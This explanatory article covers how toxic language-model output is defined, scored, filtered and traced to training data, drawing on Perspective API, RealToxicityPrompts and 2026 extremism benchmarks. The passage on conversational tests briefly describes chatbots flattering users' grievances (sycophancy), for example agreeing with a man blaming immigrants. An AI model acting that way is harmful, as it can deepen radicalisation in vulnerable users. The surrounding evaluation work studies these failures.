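# Toxic outputs from language models: where they come from and what filtering can and cannot do

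## What counts as a toxic output, and where a developer can act

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, most of it from the web, that include insults, slurs and threats. A model trained on this material can write the same things, even after an innocent opening and without provocation from a user. Researchers call this toxic output. Developers try to prevent it with filters, which remove text at some point between the raw training data and the user's screen. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes or flags any text containing a listed word. Many other filters rely on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic.

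### The definition and its limits

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, counted 241 papers that use or study the service. Developers used it to clean training data, and researchers used it to grade the resulting models. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but its definition remains in the datasets and open classifiers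 that other people built on it.

The definition depends on how readers react, and reactions differ. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Toxic comments also don't always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so such posts evidently keep some readers there longer. The people who labelled Perspective's training comments also used a looser definition than the public one. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop reproduce in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), join rudeness and driving people away with an "or", so a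 comment could be labelled toxic for rudeness alone. In practice, a toxicity score is closer to a measure of whether people find a comment rude than to a prediction that anyone will leave.

Rudeness is only one of the harms that developers filter for. If a chatbot answers a question with "Only a fool would ask that," the reply is toxic but does little other damage. Calm, numbered instructions for opening a neighbour's locked door are dangerous. "Ms Okafor lives at 12 Mill Lane and is usually out until six" is courteous but discloses private information. "One glass of wine won't hurt you" is friendly, but harmful if the user has just mentioned giving up drink after years of dependence. A toxicity classifier would probably pass the last three because none of them is worded like an insult. It can also make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless line, such as a villain's very rude remark in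 a novel.

Safety benchmarks therefore list these harms separately. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, lists twelve hazards, with separate entries for hate, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and specialized advice (on health or money, for example). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) condenses the twelve into seven, partly by merging hazards that a classifier can recognise by the same features. It groups hate with defamation as attacks on an identifiable target, and privacy with intellectual property as information that should not leak. It keeps bad advice separate from instructions to commit a crime. Hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or race, overlaps with toxicity but has a narrower range of targets, and some of it is politely worded.

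### From web page to reply

A customer might write to an online shop's complaints chatbot, "Your courier is useless. Where is my parcel?" and get the reply, "At the depot. Try reading the tracking page next time, genius." A developer could have intervened at several points in the long process that led to that reply.

The process begins with a crawler that collects billions of web pages, including forums where people answer complaints with sarcasm. At this point, before any model exists, a developer can filter out whole pages or passages within them. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts the next token of all that text well. During pretraining, a developer can still hold back documents that the model has not yet reached. But once the model has learned to answer a complaint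 with a sarcastic "genius", the habit is in the weights, and the developer can't remove it by deleting text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in the same style. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set of examples and further training on human or machine preferences between replies. At this stage, a filter can remove example conversations in which the assistant is rude and catch comparisons in which a rater preferred a snide reply to a civil one.

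The remaining steps happen each time somebody uses the chatbot. The model first receives the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, such as "You help customers of this shop. Be courteous." These seldom need filtering, but if the developer lets other businesses write their own, a check can reject an instruction to mock customers. The user's message comes next. A filter can block it or remove the abusive part, though blocking this message would turn away a customer with a fair question. The chatbot may also retrieve documents, such as the delivery record. If a driver has typed an insult about the customer into it, a filter can remove that line before the record reaches the model.

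During generation, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. A filter can set the probability of words on a blocklist to zero, but it will miss insults made of ordinary words, such as a sarcastic "genius". Developers can also try steering, which shifts the model's internal activations along a direction linked to a trait such as toxicity while it writes. The last chance to act is at delivery, when a classifier or a guard model can read the reply and withhold it or ask for another. A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms.

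### How a toxicity classifier learns from people

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described the method in *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia that was part of the collaboration from which Perspective grew. They collected 63 million comments from the site's discussion pages and paid online workers to label about 116,000 of them, with at least ten workers labeling each comment. Only 0.9% of comments in a random sample were attacks, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from. So they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, 16.9% of which were attacks.

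The workers often disagreed. When seven of ten called a comment an attack, the researchers could follow the majority and label it 1, or keep the split and label it 0.7. They tried both. Their classifiers broke each comment into short runs of words or characters (characters worked better, perhaps because they cope with misspelled swearing) and computed a score from them. Training then adjusted the classifier to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy. For a comment with label *y* and score *p* it is:

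loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For the comment labelled 0.7, using natural logarithms, a score of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.79 and a score of 0.95 gives 0.93. A score of 0.7 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.61, so the formula pushes the score towards the share of people who objected. Keeping the split in the labels also produced classifiers that better predicted the majority's verdict. On test comments, the best one slightly outperformed the pooled judgement of three workers.

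Perspective's makers used the same method on a larger scale. Rieder and Skop report that Perspective's workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" without seeing the surrounding conversation. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version trained on 38 million labelled records. It processes raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which helps with emoji and disguised spellings. According to Conversation AI, the research group behind the service, Perspective's scores still measure a text's similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Any bias in the labels, for instance against a dialect, passes into the scores.

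### What a score of 0.7 means

A score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the insult is worse, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out. A mild but unmistakable "you're an idiot" can score higher than a veiled but much crueller remark. Perspective has a separate attribute, severe toxicity, for detecting the "very toxic" end of the scale.

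A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that people judge about 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 to be toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities because Jigsaw adjusted them with isotonic regression, a procedure that maps raw scores to frequencies without reversing their order. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of text.

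The objection is a serious one, and a little arithmetic gives its size. Suppose a score *s* is exactly right for the half-toxic collection. In a collection where a share *q* of the texts is toxic, and the texts are otherwise alike, the odds that a text with that score is toxic become:

odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

A text that scores 0.7 has about a 21% chance of being toxic if one text in ten is toxic, and about a 2% chance if one in a hundred is.

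Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a gap of this kind in practice. They took 1,000 tweets directed at candidates in the 2017 British general election, spread evenly across the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label them. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. The scores were much more reliable for ranking tweets, with a toxic tweet scoring higher than a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. A developer who needs real probabilities can label a sample of their own traffic and refit the scores to it. When Vidgen and colleagues did this with their tweets, the average squared error on those they had set aside for testing fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

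### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

The operator of a filter picks a threshold, the score above which the filter removes or blocks a text. Some toxic texts will score below the threshold (misses) and some harmless ones above it (false alarms). The table gives an invented example with 100 texts, of which 10 are toxic.

| | Filter removes | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
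| Harmless | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, and people who overlook this overrate the filter. More than half of the 17 texts it removed were harmless, even though its false positive rate was only 10%. Raising the threshold might leave 5 toxic and 2 harmless texts in the first column, which would lower recall to 50% and the false positive rate to about 2%.

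Real collections are usually more lopsided. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which recall was 63% and the false positive rate was 0.34%. In 100,000 Wikipedia comments containing about 900 attacks, the classifier would catch about 570, miss 330 and flag nearly 340 harmless comments. The researchers wanted the misses and false alarms to nearly cancel because they were estimating how common attacks are. A developer protecting children or running a forum for novelists has no reason to want the same balance. Small changes in the threshold can matter a good deal. For example, one candidate in the British election data received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

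### What the model is disposed to do, and what gets through

Some filters change what the model is disposed to do, while others change only what gets through. Recall and false positive rate describe a filter's decisions, but they don't show which kind of filter it is. A model's disposition here is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies to a given input, which its weights determine. Removing pages from the pretraining text or rude examples from the fine-tuning set leads to different weights. Screening a customer's message, a retrieved document or a finished reply does not change the weights. The system prompt and steering don't change them either, although both alter what the model writes while they are in place. Gehman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between methods that train the model further and methods that change only how it selects words.

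Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's reply filter, and will then see the outputs that the filter would have blocked. Mistakes in filtering the training data are harder to undo than mistakes in filtering replies. A developer can change the threshold on a reply filter in an afternoon, but if a classifier wrongly discards a page before pretraining, the model is trained without it.

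In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared filtering the training data with filtering the output, using a model of 1.4 billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by present standards. They gave it toxic openings, drew 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. With no new filter, this happened for 87% of the openings. Training only on documents that scored no higher than 0.05, which meant discarding 78% of the training documents, reduced the figure to 41%. Filtering only the output reduced it to 31%. For each continuation, the system generated up to four candidates, stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it kept the one the classifier rated least toxic. With both filters, the figure was 8%. The output filter did better on this measure, but the model was still as likely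 to generate toxic text as before, because the filter only hid the rejected candidates. The training filter's result also needs some caution, because the researchers used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the model's output.

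## Measuring how often a model produces toxic text

The 87% and 41% in the comparison by Welbl and colleagues are scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark Gehman and colleagues built in 2020. They measure the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation at least once in 25 tries. A developer usually wants to know instead how many of the replies users see will be toxic. Estimating that from these scores requires some arithmetic and some idea of how often the classifier is wrong.

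### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from a public collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each of four ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so a plain random sample would have contained few. The researchers then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored each half.

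Half of the full sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, because the toxic part of a sentence usually falls in just one half. For example, cutting "The new manager seems friendly, but her deputy is a complete moron" in half leaves a harmless prompt about a friendly manager. Gehman and colleagues report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and the results for non-toxic prompts matter more to a developer whose users are mostly polite.

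To test a model, a researcher gives it a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average, and lets it write up to 20 more. The model does this 25 times for each prompt, choosing randomly among the more likely tokens so that the continuations differ. Perspective then scores every continuation, for a total of 2.5 million scores across the benchmark.

Two metrics summarise these scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or higher. If three prompts had highest scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.57 and the toxicity probability 0.67. The table lists the results for OpenAI's first three GPT models.

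| | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

These were base models from 2018 to 2020, and their scores are now out of date. GPT-3 scored about the same as the version of GPT-2 in the table, though it had more than a thousand times as many parameters.

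A Perspective score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A higher expected maximum is therefore safer to read as greater certainty that a model's worst output is toxic, although Gehman and colleagues read it as a sign that the output is more toxic. The metric also depends on how many texts the model generates. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

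### From a benchmark score to a rate

Suppose that every continuation has the same probability *p* of being toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that all 25 are harmless is (1 − *p*)^25, so the chance of at least one toxic continuation is:

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^25

GPT-2 scored 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. Setting the formula equal to 0.48 gives (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.52, so *p* is about 2.6%, or one continuation in 39. Its score of 0.88 on toxic prompts corresponds to a *p* of about 8.1%. By this simple estimate, reading the 0.48 as the share of continuations that are toxic overstates GPT-2's rate on non-toxic prompts by a factor of almost twenty.

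Some prompts are riskier than others, which the simple reading ignores. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from each of the five unmodified models they tested. For 327 prompts, even the versions they had tried to detoxify produced one. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

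If some prompts lead to toxic text more often than others, a score of 0.48 can correspond to an average rate above 2.6%. Suppose half the prompts lead to a toxic continuation 10% of the time and the other half 0.13% of the time. The toxicity probability is again 0.48, but the average rate is about 5%, roughly double. This happens because a prompt counts once whether one or all 25 of its continuations are toxic. The 2.6% is therefore the lowest average rate that fits GPT-2's result.

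Differences between prompts can even make toxicity probability rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A writes a toxic continuation 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B writes one half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. A's toxicity probability is 0.22 and B's is 0.10, so B looks safer, yet it writes five times as much toxic text. A researcher who has all the scores can avoid this error by also reporting the overall share of continuations that were toxic.

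Comparisons also need to account for the number of tries. Gehman and colleagues report drawing only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, a steering method that took 14 seconds per continuation, but they list its result of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts beside results from methods given 25 tries. If the 0.17 comes from 10 tries, the formula allows a figure of up to 0.37 for 25. At 0.37, PPLM would still beat unmodified GPT-2, but by much less than in the published results.

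A model with a low toxicity rate can still produce a lot of toxic text. A model with *p* = 0.1% on every prompt would have a toxicity probability of about 0.025, far below anything in the table, but it would write about 1,000 toxic replies in a million. A tester who reads 1,000 of its replies has a 37% chance of finding no toxic ones. The tester would need to see about 3,000 replies in a row without a toxic one to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Those replies should come from the product's own traffic, because the benchmark deliberately contains far more toxic sentences than ordinary web text.

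When toxic replies are this rare, a classifier can wrongly flag more harmless replies than there are toxic ones. The Wikipedia classifier of Wulczyn and colleagues caught 63% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. If it performed equally well on a million chatbot replies, 1,000 of them toxic, it would flag about 630 toxic replies and 3,400 harmless ones. A developer who relied on that count would report a toxicity rate of 0.4%, four times the true rate of 0.1%.

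### Comparing the scores with human judgement

RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's scores with the judgements of three of its researchers. They agreed 88% of the time on 100 web documents but 80% of the time on 100 texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The check was small, but it suggests a problem that Welbl and colleagues later raised, that Perspective was trained on comments people wrote in online discussions and a model's output is a different kind of text.

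Another reason Welbl and colleagues used human raters was that their combinations of filters and steering had pushed the benchmark scores almost to zero, with toxicity probabilities of 0.01 on non-toxic prompts. They doubted that further gains on an imperfect classifier would mean anything. The raters judged 300 continuations from each version of the model. The researchers included extra continuations with high toxicity scores, since a random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any, and then weighted the ratings to correct the averages.

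At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. They also saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity already in the prompt, choosing between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers (about 1%), counted "very toxic" and "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.

To measure how far the raters agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

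α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labelling. It was 0.49 for the unmodified model, so the raters disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. Earlier studies of abusive language found similar levels of agreement. This disagreement also limits how well any classifier can match the raters, because a single score can't match all three when they disagree with each other.

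On average, methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the human raters' scores, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, Welbl and colleagues found that the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and this gap widened as the detoxification became stronger. With the strongest methods, the raters did not consider most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic to be toxic.

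Base rates explain part of the pattern. Detoxification removes insults but leaves many of the harmless sentences that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic, so these false alarms make up a growing share of the high scores. A disproportionate share of the false alarms mentioned identity. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further training to lower the score at that point would mostly teach the model to avoid the subject.

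Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores on dialect. By Perspective's scores, the same strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 when prompted with tweets in African-American English, compared with 0.14 for tweets in white-aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found similarly low toxicity in both. These samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the ratings do not support the difference in Perspective's scores.

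Some false scores came from the length limit. Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut "assembly" down to "ass", which is enough to set off a toxicity classifier. Twenty tokens are also often too few for a person to tell what a sentence is about. Welbl and colleagues repeated the automatic test with longer continuations and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. The overall results were similar, and agreement between Perspective and the raters tended to improve with length. Anyone still using the benchmark can make both changes with little effort.

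### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, weeks before it closes. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February and does not help users move to another tool. The closure will affect more than comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective in developing their models. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

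Even while the service ran, scores from different years were hard to compare. Jigsaw retrained the underlying classifier without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 check by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks.

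A reader can't always tell from a published table whether Perspective changed between measurements. Welbl and colleagues copied GPT-2's results from the 2020 paper and compared them with their own model's 2021 results. Without a prompt, the toxicity probabilities were 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for the newer model. The researchers link the improvement to cleaner training data, which is plausible, but a change in Perspective between the two papers could account for some of it.

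From January 2027, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new text. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to place a future model on the same scale. To compare a future model with an old one, a researcher would have to run one fixed classifier on the outputs of both. This is easy with GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download, but with a withdrawn commercial model it is possible only if somebody saved the outputs.

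The replacements have weaknesses of their own. Hartmann and colleagues consider three kinds:

- Detoxify, the most used open classifier, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits much of Perspective's idea of toxicity. Its makers warn that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which is how comparisons with Perspective went wrong.
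- Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma follow whatever list of harms their user writes, so two teams with different lists are measuring different things, even if they use the same model.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with a fixed version. They also recommend that researchers who use a language model as the judge publish its settings and instructions. These steps are modest, and a lab that had followed them since 2020 could still check its results today.

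Perspective's old scores can also mislead because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A 20-token continuation fits easily, but an insult in the fourth paragraph of an assistant's reply could go unscored. Perspective also gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a model that often swore in Hindi could have appeared less toxic than one that rarely swore in English.

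### Testing assistants in conversation

RealToxicityPrompts tests a model as autocomplete, by having it finish somebody else's sentence. An assistant receives a whole message, can decline to answer it, and may talk to the same person for an hour. It can also do harm politely, for instance by telling a user who blames immigrants for ruining his town that he is right to be angry. Several tests from 2026 therefore score whole conversations, using written criteria that cover more harms than toxicity.

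The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, used its Elevate benchmark to test 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that most earlier work on AI and extremism dealt with practical help, such as planning attacks or writing propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when a person's motive for violence may still be forming.

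*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes how the foundation and an organisation called Digital Public Square built the benchmark. They first wrote messages that a user vulnerable to radicalisation might send, based on published material about real cases of extremism. A panel that included people who work with those leaving extremist movements checked whether the messages were realistic. An AI system then played the user in a conversation of several turns with each chatbot, and judges scored the whole conversation against a rubric. The plan was to compare AI judges with human ones, using the experts' verdicts as the standard.

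In some scenarios, the user seeks information, and the chatbot has to notice a risk and decline to answer, or answer only in part. In the rest, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it worse. Rice links the grievance scenarios to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. The rubric's baseline criterion, avoiding ideological escalation, covers both what a chatbot endorses and what it introduces unprompted.

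A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice says the foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins at this early stage, and the human judges disagreed too. The choice is reasonable, but a conversation that narrowly fails then counts the same as one that every judge fails, so readers can't tell from the failure rate alone whether a chatbot's mistakes are debatable or clear. Publishing the votes would solve this, much as keeping disagreement in the labels helped Wulczyn and colleagues train their classifiers.

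The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, used human testers in a similar study, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026). According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, ISD's researchers tested ten systems, including general assistants such as ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, companion chatbots such as Replika, and Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab. The conversations involved antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In each, the simulated user was either curious about extremist ideas, already convinced and looking for confirmation, or considering harmful action.

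Two analysts began parallel conversations with the same prompts and then adapted their follow-up messages. Ten systems, three ideologies, three phases and two analysts give the reported total of 180 tests, and the 1,800 pairs of prompts and replies average ten per test. Adapting the messages makes a conversation more natural, but no two systems faced quite the same test. Because there were only about two conversations for each combination of system, ideology and phase, the results are more useful for finding kinds of failure than for ranking chatbots that did similarly well.

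Failure rates for conversations are also not comparable with rates for single replies. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of failing, about 10% of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the 25 continuations. Real replies aren't independent, because once a chatbot has agreed with a hostile claim, its agreement becomes part of the text it continues, which could make the next failure more likely.

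The results also depend heavily on how hard testers try to elicit harmful content. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), conducted in May and June 2026, found that about one in three adversarial conversations with four consumer chatbots ended in harmful content, with large differences between the products. The researchers tested in English and French and covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian online safety law. They reported results from the public websites separately from those obtained through the developers' programming interfaces, since the same company's model can have different safeguards in each. Because the one-in-three figure is a share of deliberate attacks, a developer can't use it to estimate how many toxic replies to expect in a million ordinary ones. A low share doesn't prove that a chatbot is well designed either, because one that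 refused every request would score zero, and only a test of over-refusal would reveal the problem.

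## Tracing toxic output to training data and to prompts

You can't tell from a toxicity rate why a model produces toxic text. A model may insult people because it learned to from its training text or because something in the prompt led it to, and the remedies are different. Screening users' messages will hide a habit learned in training only some of the time. If the insult came from a retrieved document, retraining the model is an expensive way to fix a fault in the retrieval.

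### How a model learns when abuse comes next

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. Suppose the words "The referee is a complete" occur 1,000 times in the training text, and an insult follows 200 times. If we count only whether an insult follows, a model that gives insults a probability of 20% has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives them 1% has an average loss of 0.93. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the model towards 20%, even if its developer would prefer 1%.

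After "The referee gave a complete", insults almost never follow, and the model lowers its loss by learning that too. It ends up with a separate probability of abuse for every possible opening, rather than one general level of rudeness. Its overall rate of toxic output is:

toxicity rate = sum over all prompts *x* of (share of prompts that are *x*) × P(toxic output | *x*)

Whether a model produces toxic text depends on its input and on how it responds to that input. The input comes from users, documents and system prompts, while training determines the response tendencies. Every toxic reply depends on both, so researchers cannot attribute one share of the toxicity to training and the rest to prompts. But they can change the training text while keeping the prompts the same, or change the prompts while keeping the model the same, and measure how much the rate of toxic replies changes.

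### Same prompts, different training text

Gehman and colleagues ran the first kind of test on GPT-2. They took about 150,000 documents from an open imitation of its training corpus and trained two copies of the model further, one on non-toxic documents and the other on toxic ones. The table gives each copy's toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries.

| Further training of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
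|---|---|---|---|
| On toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| On non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The first column is the best evidence about the effect of training data, because the model is given no prompt, only a marker for the start of a text. Since every text starts from that same marker, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^25 applies without having to account for some prompts being riskier than others. It gives a rate of 1.6% for the original GPT-2, 0.4% after training on non-toxic text and about 10% after training on toxic text. The choice of documents alone changed the rate by a factor of roughly 27.

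The table also allows a rough comparison of the two causes. GPT-2 trained further on clean text still did worse on toxic prompts (0.59) than the original model did on harmless ones (0.48). Harmless prompts can lower the rate as well as raise it. The version trained on toxic text scored 0.93 with no prompt but 0.77 when given a harmless half-sentence to finish.

Further training is not quite equivalent to changing the pretraining data, because the model has already learned from the original text. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised some of the toxic text, or that toxic examples stand out and are harder to unlearn. Comparing models with different pretraining avoids this problem but introduces others. Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2's original corpus and found that 4.3% of its roughly 8 million documents were toxic, or some 340,000. Welbl and colleagues trained their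 standard model on C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist, and report that 0.6% of it is toxic.

The C4 model's unprompted toxicity probability of 0.16 corresponds to a toxicity rate of 0.7%, and GPT-2's 0.33 corresponds to 1.6%. The share of toxic documents in the C4 model's training data was about a seventh of the share in GPT-2's, and the C4 model wrote a little under half as much toxic text without a prompt. On toxic prompts, the two models' toxicity probabilities were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Cleaner data seems to have reduced unprompted toxicity with little effect on responses to toxic prompts.

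The C4 model was also about ten times the size of this GPT-2, had a different design, and may have been scored with a different version of Perspective. Welbl and colleagues got cleaner evidence by retraining the same model on C4 with more and more documents filtered out. The unprompted figure fell from 0.16 to 0.04 at the strictest setting. The fall wasn't smooth (the middle setting scored 0.11 and the loosest 0.09), and the strictest version was trained on a much smaller variety of text, but size and design can't explain this drop. Later experiments varied the toxic share more directly by adding measured amounts of text from the forum 4chan to the training data.

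Model size doesn't explain the differences among the older models either. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were about the same size, but GPT-1, which was trained on books, took fewer unprompted tries to produce a text with a high toxicity score. Gehman and colleagues link this to the high toxicity of those books. GPT-2 and GPT-3 may have had similar results because OpenAI designed GPT-3's corpus to resemble GPT-2's.

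### Finding the documents responsible

A developer who knows that 4.3% of a corpus is toxic can look up the sources to find out where the toxic text came from. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit and blocked some offensive communities there. Gehman and colleagues still found 40,000 documents in the data that people had also shared on The_Donald, a community that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 shared on WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. These figures are minimums because the researchers could trace only documents that also appeared in the open imitation, which recorded web addresses. In that imitation, news sites with poor ratings for factual reliability had a larger share of toxic articles.

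A list of suspicious sources still doesn't connect a particular document to a particular output. The direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the output became less likely, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. They ask how the probability of an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

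influence = −∇log P(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The rightmost term, ∇L(example), is the gradient of the example's loss, a list of how much that loss would change if each weight rose a little. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction. H is the Hessian, a table describing how sharply the loss over the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse of H estimates how much the example shifts each weight, with smaller shifts for weights whose changes would sharply raise the corpus loss. The remaining term, ∇log P(output), lists how much each weight affects the log-probability of the output. Multiplying each weight's shift by its effect on the log-probability and adding up the results gives the influence.

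Take-up of a single example is easiest to see in a model with one weight. If counting a forum post more heavily would raise the weight by 0.002, and each unit of that weight adds 50 to the log-probability of an insult, the post's influence is 0.002 × 50 = 0.1, so the insult would become about 10% more likely. Inverting H exactly is impossible in practice for a model with a billion weights, so researchers use an approximation that treats the layers as independent.

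In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard method on toxicity, and it worked badly. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens from the same imitation of GPT-2's corpus. They then calculated each training example's average influence on a large set of toxic continuations, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

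The highest-scoring examples often contained ordinary tokens such as punctuation and "the", which help a model write any text, toxic or not. To correct for this, Coalson and colleagues subtracted each example's influence on non-toxic continuations. They also scored tokens separately, because a long article about a football match may contain one abusive quotation, and a single score for the article would either miss the quotation or flag the whole article.

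Their method then selects tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with documents in which such tokens are numerous and strong. It adds the neighbouring tokens and stops once it has chosen 2% of the corpus. The model still sees these tokens during training, but the loss changes sign on them:

loss = −(sum of log *p* over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log *p* over selected tokens)

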